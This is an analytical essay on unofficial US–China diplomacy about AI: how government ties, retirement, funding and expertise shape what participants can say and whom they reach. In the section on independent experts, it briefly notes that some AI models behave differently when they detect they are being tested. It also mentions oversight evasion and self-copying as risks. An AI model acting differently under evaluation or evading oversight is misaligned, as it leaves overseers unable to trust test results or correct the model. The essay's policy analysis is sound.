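The last two rows are judgements, and people will vary. An adviser with tenure and a second career could manage without a consultancy, so their position is much safer than a young diplomat's. But a government can stop consulting an adviser without giving a reason, whereas dismissing a career official usually takes some procedure. An adviser who values the access may therefore censor themselves without any rule or instruction. Chinese advisers face similar pressures, and China's law on state secrets also requires people with access to secrets to get approval before going abroad.

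Part-time advisers are not bound by instructions or most attendance rules. Those who hold a clearance must still follow secrecy and reporting rules, and most advisers are also constrained by wanting to be asked again. An adviser who carries an official message gives up most of their remaining freedom.

### Kissinger's channel to Hanoi, 1967

Henry Kissinger did this during the Vietnam War. In June 1967 two Frenchmen, Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, offered to act as go-betweens for the United States and North Vietnam. They approached Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who had consulted on the war for the Johnson administration, according to an essay republished by Almendron. Kissinger knew Marcovich, a biologist, from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Aubrac, who held a senior post at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization,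 was an old friend of Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's leader. The two Frenchmen met Ho in Hanoi in July. American officials called the channel Pennsylvania.

Kissinger's consultancy mattered most in August. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 17 and 18 August he gave the Frenchmen an offer from the US government. The United States would stop bombing North Vietnam if this would lead promptly to productive discussions and if the North Vietnamese would not take advantage of the halt. Marcovich and Aubrac thought the second "if" sounded too conditional for Hanoi, and suggested a phrase that Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that". Kissinger cabled Washington to recommend the change, and the State Department agreed by 18 August.

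Kissinger's government ties let him give the Frenchmen an authorised offer and have it reworded within two days. A professor without those ties could have told Washington about the Frenchmen's contacts, but could not have done either of these things. Yet President Johnson could still have disowned the exchange, because Kissinger was only a consultant and the Frenchmen were private citizens of a third country. Kissinger's ties also limited his freedom. He might well have agreed with the Frenchmen at once about the wording, but he had to ask before he could accept it.

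The new phrase softened the wording but kept the condition. Hanoi had long insisted on an unconditional end to the bombing before any talks, and by mid-1967 this seemed to be its one remaining demand, according to the *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Within days of the offer, American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily. North Vietnam refused to let the Frenchmen return, so they had to pass the message to its representative in Paris. The United States suspended raids close to the city from 24 August, but in September Hanoi rejected the offer as conditional. Johnson made the terms public in a speech in San Antonio at the end of that month, and the channel closed in October.

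The Almendron essay argues that Pennsylvania came very close to success. Hanoi's reply makes that hard to accept, but the American raids may have hardened that reply, and formal talks did begin in Paris the following May, after Johnson had cut back the bombing. Kissinger could reach the State Department within hours, but he had no such influence over the people who chose the bombing targets. The North Vietnamese saw the raids as better evidence of American intentions than anything Kissinger, a Harvard professor, could send them.

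### The autonomy dilemma

Kissinger's channel carried one message for a few months. When unofficial talks depend on governments for decades, those ties may also affect what participants think of discussing. The Philippine political scientist Herman Kraft called this the "autonomy dilemma" in a 2000 article reprinted in *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Ball and Kwa, 2010). Closeness to government gives participants privileged information and direct influence on policy, but it weakens their capacity for critical thought.

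Kraft studied two networks: a group of research institutes from the member states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, which the institutes helped to found in 1993. Officials attended the Council in a private capacity. Kraft reports that observers considered this a "polite fiction", because nobody could tell where the official role ended.

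The networks influenced governments. From 1993 the institutes met ASEAN's foreign ministers every year, and their advice helped bring about the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments discuss security. In 2001 the forum adopted a working definition of preventive diplomacy that one of the council's groups had drafted. But when Hun Sen seized power in Cambodia in 1997, shortly before the country was due to join ASEAN, some of the institutes drafted a critical statement and others blocked it as interference in another state's affairs. The statement reached some foreign ministers, but the network never issued it under its own name. The council had also hoped to be a safe place for discussing Taiwan, but China joined in December 1996 on condition that the council never discuss it.

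Sheldon Simon, another contributor to Ball and Kwa's book, found a less visible form of the same problem. Security specialists tended to limit their ideas to what they believed governments would accept. Participants who know what a government would refuse stop proposing it, and after a few years they may stop having such ideas.

Kraft's examples do not show that officials in the room caused the narrowing. China imposed its condition about Taiwan from outside, as a requirement for joining. In the Cambodian case, Kraft blames the make-up of the network, because some newer member institutes were government agencies and behaved like government representatives. Excluding individual officials would have changed neither outcome. The council may also have been right that a regional security body without China was worth less than one that avoided Taiwan.

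According to Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist who later co-chaired the council, its founders wanted independence from official control so that people could discuss sensitive matters fairly freely. But they included officials because they believed that without them the council would attract no government money and governments would not appreciate its work. They thought an idea's chances of being put into practice should count for as much as its quality, and they wanted senior military officers as well as diplomats. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, still holds that unofficial talks must feed into official channels to be meaningful. Kennedy told NPR that he thinks the US–China talks also need some support from both governments to work.

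Kraft largely concedes this. He found that people could speak their minds at meetings of activist groups that kept their distance from governments, but that these meetings lacked an audience able and willing to act. He proposed that the institutes work with these groups and pass their ideas on to officials. In a 2009 postscript, he observed that the council had responded to its dilemma by moving even closer to the governments' forum, and wondered whether this was the only way to go.

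### Briefing officials outside the room

Organisers can keep some of the access a serving official provides without having one in the room. The American team in the Thailand talks tried to do this by meeting with Pentagon offices. Less formally, the former senior official who spoke to DefenseScoop said that people who have left government debrief old colleagues "over a beer" and hope that the Chinese participants do the same. In Southeast Asia, Indonesian officials suggested in 2007 that the council and the governments' forum hold their technical meetings back to back, so that experts and officials could talk in between.

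Briefings also avoid most of the American rules. The Marine Corps order exempts events that the Pentagon hosts, so an officer who would need permission to attend a meeting in Beijing can hear a professor describe it at the Pentagon without asking. An American official who listens to an American professor has no foreign contact to report.

An official who stays out of the talks cannot ask the Chinese side a follow-up question or notice who looked uncomfortable when a subject came up. The Chinese participants also never hear from anyone who knows what Washington is currently arguing about. A briefing before the talks can fill part of that gap if the official explains to the scholars which questions are still open. But if the official also lists subjects to avoid, the scholars are in effect under instructions, and the autonomy dilemma arises again.

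Talks without officials are not fully candid either. DefenseScoop published the American team's arrangements with the Pentagon, so the Chinese participants can assume that anything interesting they say will reach an American official within weeks. They may welcome that when they have a message to send, but they may also keep their doubts to themselves.

An official who hears that "a Chinese participant" would accept joint testing will want to know whether the speaker was a student or someone who advises a ministry, but the Chatham House Rule forbids the person giving the briefing to say. The two delegations could agree beforehand to let participants describe speakers to their own governments in general terms, such as "an adviser to the science ministry". If the delegation has only one such adviser, though, the description would identify the speaker.

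## Do retired officials speak more freely, and how long does their access last?

Organisers who cannot get a serving official often invite a retired one, hoping for someone who will speak openly and can still call former colleagues. The longer officials have been out of office, the less they risk by speaking openly, but the fewer people they still know in government.

### What changes when someone leaves office

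A retired American official no longer has to follow instructions or worry about promotion. The Pentagon's limits on think-tank events do not cover former staff, and SEAD 3's rules on foreign travel and contacts apply to them only if they keep a clearance or a sensitive position.

Americans who receive a security clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review. The government did not argue in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it. A retired general therefore has to be almost as careful as a serving one when a Chinese professor asks about AI and military targeting.

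Retired Chinese officials have further reasons for caution. Most senior officials belong to the Communist Party and remain members after they retire. In May 2022 the party leadership told retired officials not to comment improperly on its major policies or spread politically negative remarks. China's secrets law also restricts travel abroad for a period after someone leaves a post with access to secrets. Retirement probably gives Chinese participants less freedom to disagree with their government than it gives Americans.

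People also defend their own past decisions. The Biden administration introduced broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. Someone who helped write them will probably argue for them in a Track II meeting without being told to, and may do so more stubbornly than a successor who can blame the previous administration.

Some former officials also hope to return to government, as Colin Kahl did in 2021. A nominee for a senior post may have to explain to senators what they said in Beijing. That prospect matters more to a 45-year-old former White House aide than to a general who has retired for good.

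### Do retirees actually say more?

No one seems to have published a comparison of what the same people said in closed meetings before and after leaving office, so the evidence comes mostly from public remarks. Sarah Beran did not publicly describe how her team had used Track II to test ideas about military talks until she had left the government. A serving official who described this would have made the channel harder to use again.

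Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, was blunter. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chu defended AI talks at a public event in July 2026 as a way to see where China was going. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. A serving diplomat would hardly have said this in public while the two governments were preparing for talks. Her remark also gave any Chinese scholar who read it a new reason to say less at the next meeting.

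Former officials also criticise government talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the 2024 Geneva round, where the Chinese delegation mainly wanted export controls lifted, left some of them sceptical of official AI dialogue. Ryan Hass was equally harsh about that round, but he had served under President Obama, so he was judging other people's work. Criticism from someone who had planned the Geneva meeting would be better evidence that leaving office makes people candid.

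The October 2025 digital economy dialogue provides some evidence from inside a meeting, since former officials led both delegations. In the joint text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the Americans accepted that China's controls on rare earths were affecting the US chip and defence industries. The Chinese accepted that using those controls in retaliation could cost China market share. Each admission was awkward for that side's government, because the two presidents were bargaining over these measures that same week. But the text also records Chinese participants describing the controls as a reciprocal response to American restrictions, which was Beijing's argument. It also doesn't identify which participants made the admissions, so they may have come from the scholars or business people.

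Some retirees remain careful for the sake of the talks. The former senior official in the Thailand series had left government years earlier but spoke to DefenseScoop only anonymously. That official and Jack Shanahan both asked DefenseScoop to hold its story until the meeting was over.

Retired officials seem freer to explain how governments work and to criticise other people's decisions. There is much weaker evidence that they are more open about their own, and they are hardly freer to discuss secret matters.

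### What a lost connection costs a lobbyist

Researchers have measured the value of a former official's contacts in lobbying, where clients pay for those contacts. Lobbyists who used to work in Congress often say that clients want their expertise, while critics say clients want their connections. Researchers cannot tell from earnings alone who is right, because the same lobbyists usually have both expertise and connections.

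Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the value of lobbyists' knowledge from the value of their connections by looking at what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left Congress. The lobbyist knew as much as before but had lost a connection. Lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and larger when the senator was more senior.

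In *The Power of K Street*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that former staffers' revenue fell abruptly when the politician they had worked for left office. They argue that this sudden drop would not be explained by a gradual decline in both careers, which could happen because weak staff may end up with weak politicians. The working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), also found the drop among a small group whose senators had left unexpectedly.

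The typical lobbyist lost about $177,000 a year for at least three years. In *The revolving door*, Draca (2012) calls this part of a lobbyist's appeal "perishable". But if $177,000 was 24 per cent of revenue, the lobbyist still brought in about $560,000 a year, which must have come from expertise, reputation and other contacts.

The comparison with unofficial talks is imperfect for several reasons:

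- Revenue shows what clients will pay for a connection. It does not show whether anyone in the Senate listened.
- A lobbyist usually wants something from an official. Someone back from Beijing is offering information, which an official may want even from a stranger.
- The study follows the loss of one powerful patron, while a retired official may know dozens of people in several departments.
- Lobbyists were more likely to leave the industry after their politician had gone. If those who lost most also quit, the revenue figures may understate the damage.

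The study suggests that a retired official can lose access suddenly because of a change in someone else's career. Neither its 24 per cent figure nor any other rate in it can be used as the rate at which retired officials lose access each year.

Suppose a retired official has 20 useful contacts in government, ten political appointees and ten career staff, and a fifth of each group leaves every year. After two years about 13 remain. If the presidency then changes party and all the appointees go, only about six are left. Career contacts may be lost to cuts as well. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the staff of the National Security Council, and the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 people.

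### Knowledge that dates within months

Retirees also lose touch with the subject, and AI changes unusually fast. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The gap had been about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. An official who left when the gap was 15 per cent, and argued that the United States was far enough ahead to dictate terms, would soon have been badly out of date.

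Retired officials can look up benchmark scores, but it is harder for them to replace secret assessments and knowledge of arguments inside the government. Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April 2026, raised concern in both countries because it could carry out cyberattacks. Someone who left the White House in January 2025 had been out for 15 months by then, and would know how officials reacted only if a former colleague told them. They would also have no inside experience of AI talks run through trade consultations, as the September 2026 round was.

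Knowledge of how governments prepare for summits lasts longer. On the Brookings podcast of July 2026, Hass, who had helped run Xi's 2015 state visit to Washington, reasoned that Presidents Trump and Xi would not have announced an AI dialogue in May unless they expected some progress before their next meeting in September. His reasoning held up, as the governments held their talks and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. But such experience can also mislead. The host of a German Marshall Fund podcast on which Beran appeared called the May summit atypical because such meetings usually involve far more preparation.

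### Biden-era officials under the Trump administration

American officials who served under President Biden have had to work with a Republican administration since January 2025. Ten days before Trump took office, Kahl said at the Brookings webinar that his delegation would next meet the Chinese team at the Munich Security Conference that February. As a former under secretary of defense, he still understood how the Pentagon worked, but the political appointees he had served with were about to leave.

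Evidence from lobbying gives a rough idea of how much party matters. Andrew Eggers, cited by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, found that lobbyists with Democratic connections earned a larger share of total lobbying revenue when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House. For former staff, the pattern was clearest on issues that were not ideological. AI safety may also not be ideological, but officials can still distrust the person who raises it.

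Some former officials have lost their formal access. In March 2025 Trump revoked the security clearances of several opponents, including Jake Sullivan and the former secretary of state Antony Blinken, and ordered agencies to stop them entering secure government buildings without an escort. Sullivan can still publish about AI risk, but serving officials have to consider how it would look to discuss it with him.

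Other former officials have taken part in talks since leaving government. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss how humans might lose control of advanced AI. Steven Kelly had been a cybersecurity official in Biden's White House, and Mark Beall had worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Karson Elmgren is a researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They travelled as private individuals, though they write that they "made the American case". They met Chinese officials as well as researchers.

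Kelly contributed a method that American intelligence agencies have used for decades, which is to agree in advance on the early signs of a crisis and then watch for them. That method stays useful after a change of president. For evidence of the administration's current thinking, however, the three cite a newspaper profile of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They may have had private contacts too, but nothing in their account depends on inside information.

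Beran's new job suggests that organisers still value people from the previous administration. After leaving the National Security Council in 2024, she served as deputy head of the US embassy in Beijing. In June 2026 the National Committee, which runs the digital economy dialogue, chose her to succeed Stephen Orlins as president on 10 November (Zhang, 2026, *Former US diplomat Sarah Beran to oversee US-China relations group*). She was a career diplomat for 23 years, so she presumably knows many people who stay on when the president changes.

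Former officials' knowledge also stays current for longer when a new administration keeps existing policies. The digital economy delegations judged in October 2025 that Trump had generally kept Biden's policies in their field, so the people who designed those policies still understood much of what was in force. The delegations nevertheless recommended contact points that would "survive political transitions and bureaucratic change". A simpler safeguard is for a delegation to include former officials from both parties.

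### Does American law keep former officials out?

Several American laws restrict what former officials may do for foreign governments. None generally bans an exchange of views, but some affect what a participant does afterwards.

| Law | What it restricts | How long it applies | Effect on unofficial talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207(c) of the criminal code | Former senior officials lobbying their old department on someone else's behalf | One year | May limit debriefings that press an organisation's proposals |
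| Section 207(f) of the same code | Former senior officials representing a foreign government to US officials, or advising it on how to influence them | Usually one year | Does not cover ordinary discussion, but could cover coaching |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act | Political work in the United States at a foreign party's request or direction, unless the person registers | No time limit | Matters if a participant lobbies for the other side; exempts genuine academic work |
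| Logan Act of 1799 | Unauthorised dealings with a foreign government to influence it in a dispute with the United States | Always, for every citizen | Little in practice, as no court has ever convicted anyone under it |

The one-year limit on lobbying a former department does not stop former officials from giving their own opinions. The limit exempts university staff who speak for their university, but not think tank staff who speak for their think tank. A former official with posts at both Stanford and Brookings would therefore need to be clear about whose proposal they were presenting. Another law bars the Pentagon's most senior former staff from lobbying the department for up to two years.

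The rules on helping foreign governments are stricter for China. The section 207(f) ban lasts for life for Senate-confirmed State Department officials if the client is China, and former staff from certain intelligence posts may never work for the Chinese government. An American who explains at a meeting why Washington worries about chip exports is not breaking these rules, but one who helps a Chinese official draft a request that the US Commerce Department is likely to approve might be.

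Retired military officers also need official consent before they accept pay from a foreign government, which can include a state university. A retired admiral can attend a dialogue in Beijing but should ask a lawyer before taking a speaker's fee from the host.

### Time and ideas

David Edelman made a modest case for people outside government, arguing in part that officials have no time for long studies of their own. He told Hass on the podcast that those who had left "are not the government", for better and for worse, and that he did not think Track II could ever claim more access than Track I. He hoped Track II could supply better ideas, partly because outsiders may be more creative.

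Edelman compared this with a UN group of experts on cybersecurity he had taken part in. The experts tried to anticipate where policy was heading and find common ground, and governments could then adopt some of their conclusions or walk away. Hass added that in seven years of talks with the Chinese, some meetings had seemed to achieve nothing and others had suddenly achieved a good deal.

This argument makes fading access less worrying, because retirees still have time after they lose their contacts. But an official with no time for a hundred hours of dialogue may not have time to read the results either. Somebody has to summarize them on one page and persuade the official to read it, which is harder for a stranger than for a former colleague. Edelman and Hass also take part in the dialogue they were defending. Their claim about time is plausible, but their claim about better ideas has to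 be judged by what the participants produce.

### Kissinger and Fu Ying

In July 2023 Henry Kissinger, aged 100 and out of office for 46 years, had better access in Beijing than most of the US cabinet. He met Xi, Wang Yi and the defence minister, Li Shangfu. A month earlier China had refused to let Li meet the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, because Li was under American sanctions. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and climate envoy John Kerry had just visited without seeing Xi, according to BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* (2023). White House spokesman John Kirby called it "unfortunate" that a private citizen could talk to the defence minister when the government could not, according to Geo News' *After repeated US diplomatic duds, Henry Kissinger steals show in China* (2023).

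Kissinger's access outlasted the Chinese leaders he had dealt with in the early 1970s, Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai, who both died in 1976. His later hosts had their own reasons for seeing him. The Japan Times (2023) described his 2023 visit as a familiar Chinese tactic of using old friends to get a message across. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), Xi hoped that Kissinger and others would help bring relations back on track, and Kissinger stressed how much the one-China principle mattered to Beijing.

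The BBC suggested that a private citizen could be franker with Xi than an official could. That is possible, but a guest whose invitations depend on the host's goodwill also has a reason to be polite. The Chinese account is not conclusive, because Beijing had little reason to publish any criticism.

Kissinger had a more ordinary way to report back to Washington. The State Department said only that it would not be surprised if he briefed it on his return. A source cited in Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China's President Xi* expected him to share his impressions with the government. Officials said AI came up during the visit, according to Newser's *Kissinger gets a warm welcome from Xi Jinping*, but it is absent from the ministry's account of the meeting with Xi. Wen-ti Sung of the Australian National University told the BBC to expect token gestures at most, because Beijing would keep following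 what it saw as its interests. Li disappeared from public view within weeks and lost his post in October, so Kissinger's rare contact with him was soon of very little use. Kissinger died that November.

Fu Ying's influence is harder to measure. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began soon after Americans approached her in 2019, which suggests that she could get things done. But she was still a senior legislator then, so this is weak evidence of what a retired official can achieve. The dialogue continued after she left the legislature in 2023.

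In February 2026, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, three months before Beijing agreed to official talks. She may have helped bring about that decision, but others in China were expressing similar views. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a scholar at a state academy had called in January for the official dialogue to resume. The party's newspaper, People's Daily, also described AI safety as a shared challenge just before the May summit. Fu may simply have known what the leadership was ready to hear, which is still useful to an American trying to understand Beijing.

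Fu also has an institution behind her, and its staff can keep up contacts that a retiree working alone would lose. Xiao Qian, her deputy director at Tsinghua, has taken part in the dialogue since the first round and appeared on stage with Edelman at the UN conference in Geneva in 2026.

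## What do independent experts add, and how independent are they?

Kissinger and Fu Ying had access because they had once held office. A computer scientist who has never worked for a government has to offer something else, usually technical knowledge that officials lack.

### What people without official ties can do

Officials can agree that companies should test AI models before release, but few of them can judge whether a particular test is any good. Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a reassuring result may be weak evidence of safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told a Brookings event in October 2026 that technical exchanges on problems like this could improve safety without binding either country, China Daily reported.

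Comparing results can also change what each side believes about the other. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the laboratory's findings were similar to Anthropic's. An American who doubts that China takes these risks seriously can learn more from these similar findings than from a minister's assurances.

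Independent experts can propose things that no ministry has cleared. In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing signed a list of red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. More than two years later, Brookings still advised the two governments to put off red lines until they trusted each other more. An official who signed such a list would have had to say what the government would do if a company crossed one of the lines. The scientists could leave that open, which made the list easier to sign but also meant it was not binding on anyone.

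Independent experts can also keep meeting when governments have stopped. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the official channel opened in Geneva in May 2024 ended after the change of US president, as did the State Department post that had helped to run it. The scientists met again in Venice later in 2024, and other unofficial series also continued. But governments can obstruct private talks. During the Cold War, visa problems kept some scientists away from the Pugwash conferences.

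### The 2023 guidance for organisers

The fullest advice on whom to invite comes from *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The advice is for Track II meetings on catastrophic accidents involving advanced AI. These would include people from at least the United States and China, and most participants would have a technical background.

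They preferred non-officials partly because networks of experts seemed to have helped countries cooperate on nuclear arms control. They preferred technical people because technical problems more often have a right answer that both sides can look for together, and because the habit of working together might make later policy talks easier. They also advised organisers not to dwell on military uses of AI, because doing so encourages people to think about who is winning. Their advice therefore suits the scientists' meetings better than the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which is about national security.

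Guest and colleagues wanted participants who are realistic about the difficulties, follow the meeting's rules, want to solve the problem, get on with others and have a reputation for honesty. Participants should also be well connected to the groups the meeting is meant to influence, and ready to look beyond official positions. These last two traits conflict, for the reasons Herman Kraft gave in describing the autonomy dilemma, and the guidance includes no rule for choosing between them.

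The conflict is milder when the connection is to a company. Guest and colleagues expected participants to have much of their influence privately, within their own organisations. The head of safety at an American AI company may be able to change how it tests its models without asking any ministry, and can disagree with government policy with little risk, though criticising the company is riskier. In China, laboratories are often closer to the state. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer, is quasi-governmental and receives money from the central and city governments.

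Guest and colleagues accepted that Chinese participants would on average have closer government ties than Americans, as Soviet scientists had at Pugwash, and did not think organisers should exclude them for it. They wanted everyone to understand how little influence a participant might have. Otherwise, others may feel betrayed when a participant's employer does the opposite of what that participant recommended.

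This was early advice, drawn mostly from other fields. Guest and colleagues relied on handbooks for Track II organisers, their own judgement and three earlier cases: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They found the cases through an unsystematic search. The handbooks dealt mainly with violent conflict, and the three writers, like most people in 2023, had little experience of AI safety dialogues.

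*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, May 2024) discusses a drawback of inviting technical people: they know things their governments and employers want to keep secret. Some safety methods also make a model more useful. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers makes the models easier to control but also more valuable to whoever builds them, including a rival. A participant might also reveal how advanced a country's systems are, by accident or to win trust.

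Guest and Williams recommended topics where this is less likely, such as how companies assess risks before releasing a model, which red lines to set, and how to test for abilities that would help a model evade oversight. Singer, who convenes Track II talks between American and Chinese AI experts, suggested a similar limit for official talks in 2026. He thought the two sides could compare how they organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave, but should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from it.

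### The mismatch at Geneva

In Singer's account of the Geneva talks, American technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks met Chinese foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The attendance lists show a less clear division. Two policy officials led the Americans, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, a State Department envoy for technology (White House 2024). The Commerce Department, which then housed the US AI Safety Institute, also sent people, but the White House did not name them. The Chinese delegation included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, as well as diplomats. Asia Society even argues that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva. According to Brookings, the meeting focused on military AI, but neither government mentioned this in its summary or listed its defence ministry among the participants.

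There is better evidence that the two sides wanted different conversations. US officials told reporters beforehand that they hoped to exchange views on technical risks, according to Breaking Defense. China put the head of its foreign ministry's North American department in charge, although the ministry's arms control department normally handles negotiations on AI governance. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, concluded from this that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of its relations with Washington. At the meeting, the Chinese protested against US restrictions on their AI industry. But the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, so they had not come only to discuss technical risks.

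A diplomat responsible for North America could tell Beijing that the Americans feared a dangerous model, but could hardly judge whether their fears were justified. Even well-informed Americans could make little progress with people who had come to talk about chips.

Sending independent experts would not have solved the second problem. Geopolitechs describes the same division at several expert discussions its writer attended in the months before Geneva. The Americans wanted to know whether China took the most extreme risks seriously, while most of the Chinese were more concerned about export controls and China's right to develop AI. Some of the Chinese thought their country already regulated AI better than the United States did.

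In July 2026 Brookings proposed that each government pair senior officials with technical experts from its own agencies. They would exchange methods for dealing with a short list of risks, but would not bargain or discuss export controls. Singer also wanted the US government to draw on AI companies' expertise while keeping their commercial interests in mind.

Asia Society doubts that either government has the right people to send, and describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, knows more about evaluating advanced models than any other US agency, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. Its nearest Chinese counterpart is a network of research institutes that has no official authority and does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Asia Society expects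 the two countries to need separate channels, with expert bodies comparing tests while security officials and diplomats oversee the work.

None of this helps much unless the governments agree on what the talks are for. They kept chips out of the September 2026 round, which removed one source of trouble, but they use different names for the dialogue they agreed on that month. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while China calls it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Scott Bessent expected the November round to cover checks on advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not mention them. The governments had not said publicly what would count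 as an incident or who would staff the channel for reporting one. Independent experts could help by drafting a definition of an incident, if they first have the argument about priorities that Geopolitechs describes.

### Four questions about independence

An expert who holds no government post may still depend on a government. Four questions help to show how: who employs the person, who pays for the meeting, who must approve attendance, and who reads the report afterwards. The table gives typical answers for four kinds of participant.

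| Participant | Employer | Who pays | Who approves | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese university scholar | A state university | Often the host or a foundation | Usually the university | The university, and any ministry the scholar advises |
| Scholar at a Chinese ministry's think tank | An institute tied to the ministry | The institute or the host | The institute, perhaps the ministry | The ministry |
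| American at a federally funded research centre | The organisation that runs the centre | Often the government agency that sponsors it | The employer, and the agency if the person has a clearance | The sponsoring agency |
| American academic on a private grant | A university | A foundation | Usually nobody, apart from university checks | The foundation, and any official willing to look |

Whether the Chinese scholars advise the government is a better guide to their access to officials than where they work. China's foreign ministry has little technical capacity of its own and depends heavily on outside experts, including the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan founded, according to Asia Society. Xue works for a university but also advises the government, so his views may reach officials as easily as those of someone at CCID, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry. A Tsinghua colleague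 who advises nobody has far less access.

The American at a federally funded centre resembles the scholar at the ministry's think tank. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are such centres, and RAND runs several others. Federal procurement rules require the centres to be objective and independent, but also to disclose their affairs fully to the agency that sponsors them. A Chinese participant could reasonably assume that what someone from a Pentagon-sponsored centre learns will reach the Pentagon.

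Such people may also know the most about a subject but be the least able to discuss it. Since April 2024, the national laboratories have helped assess, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could assist in making nuclear weapons.

The academic on a private grant is the most independent of the four from government, but still depends on a funder. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophes will tend to fund meetings about them. Chinese experts who would rather discuss export controls may conclude that the funder has already set the agenda.

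Adding experts from other countries does not necessarily make a meeting neutral either. Guest and colleagues observed that, apart from the United States and China, India was the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research that was not a clear American ally.

The four questions don't cover the consequences of publicly disagreeing with one's government, so two people with similar answers in the table may still differ in how freely they can speak.

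### Does anyone read what independents write?

The main objection to talks among independent experts alone is that their papers go unread, even when they are good. Asia Society reports that US officials, including those from the Commerce Department's testing centre, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts, even at international conferences both attended. Officials who do not talk to these experts in person are unlikely to study their joint statements. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks official talks matter on the Chinese side because they show that the leadership has given a "green light".

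Private talks can also backfire. Some Pugwash participants lost influence at home because others thought they were dealing improperly with an enemy. Guest and colleagues warn that hearing how dangerous AI could become makes some people keener to build it, a reaction they had seen repeatedly.

Defenders of these talks reply that governments adopt outsiders' ideas late and without giving them credit. Governments do sometimes use unofficial contacts they would rather not acknowledge. President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of consorting with communists. Yet in 1967 it sent its offer to Hanoi through Herbert Marcovich, whom Kissinger knew from Pugwash. In this case, though, the administration used a personal connection rather than an idea from the conferences.

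Asilomar is a better example of a government adopting experts' ideas, though the government did so openly. The US National Institutes of Health adopted the scientists' recommendations on genetic engineering, as did similar bodies abroad. But the institutes paid for much of that research, so they could make safety rules a condition of their grants. The big AI companies do not depend on government grants, and no agency has the same power over them.

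The reply is also hard to test, because an idea adopted late and without credit looks like one that officials had themselves. Specific proposals make better evidence than general ones. In October 2025 the digital economy delegates, some of them former officials, called for government talks on AI safety, and the two governments agreed to hold them the following May. But many other people had asked for the same thing, and Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments in the meantime. The delegates also made a more unusual proposal, for a high-level dialogue on loss of control between laboratories and safety experts. If the governments set one up, the delegates would have a stronger claim to have influenced them.

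Some ideas don't need a government to adopt them. An American company and a Chinese laboratory could each start using a better test for loss of control as soon as their scientists agreed on it. But somebody would have to persuade officials to accept a duty to warn the other country about an accident.

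## How can the other side tell whether a participant speaks for a government?

Suppose a Chinese professor tells an unofficial meeting that Beijing would accept a duty to warn Washington about serious AI accidents. The professor may be giving a private opinion. A ministry may have asked the professor to test the idea and report how the Americans react, much as Sarah Beran's team tested its own ideas after 2022. Or the leadership may have decided to make an offer and chosen the professor to deliver it. The statement would sound the same in all three cases, and an American who hears it has to decide what to tell Washington.

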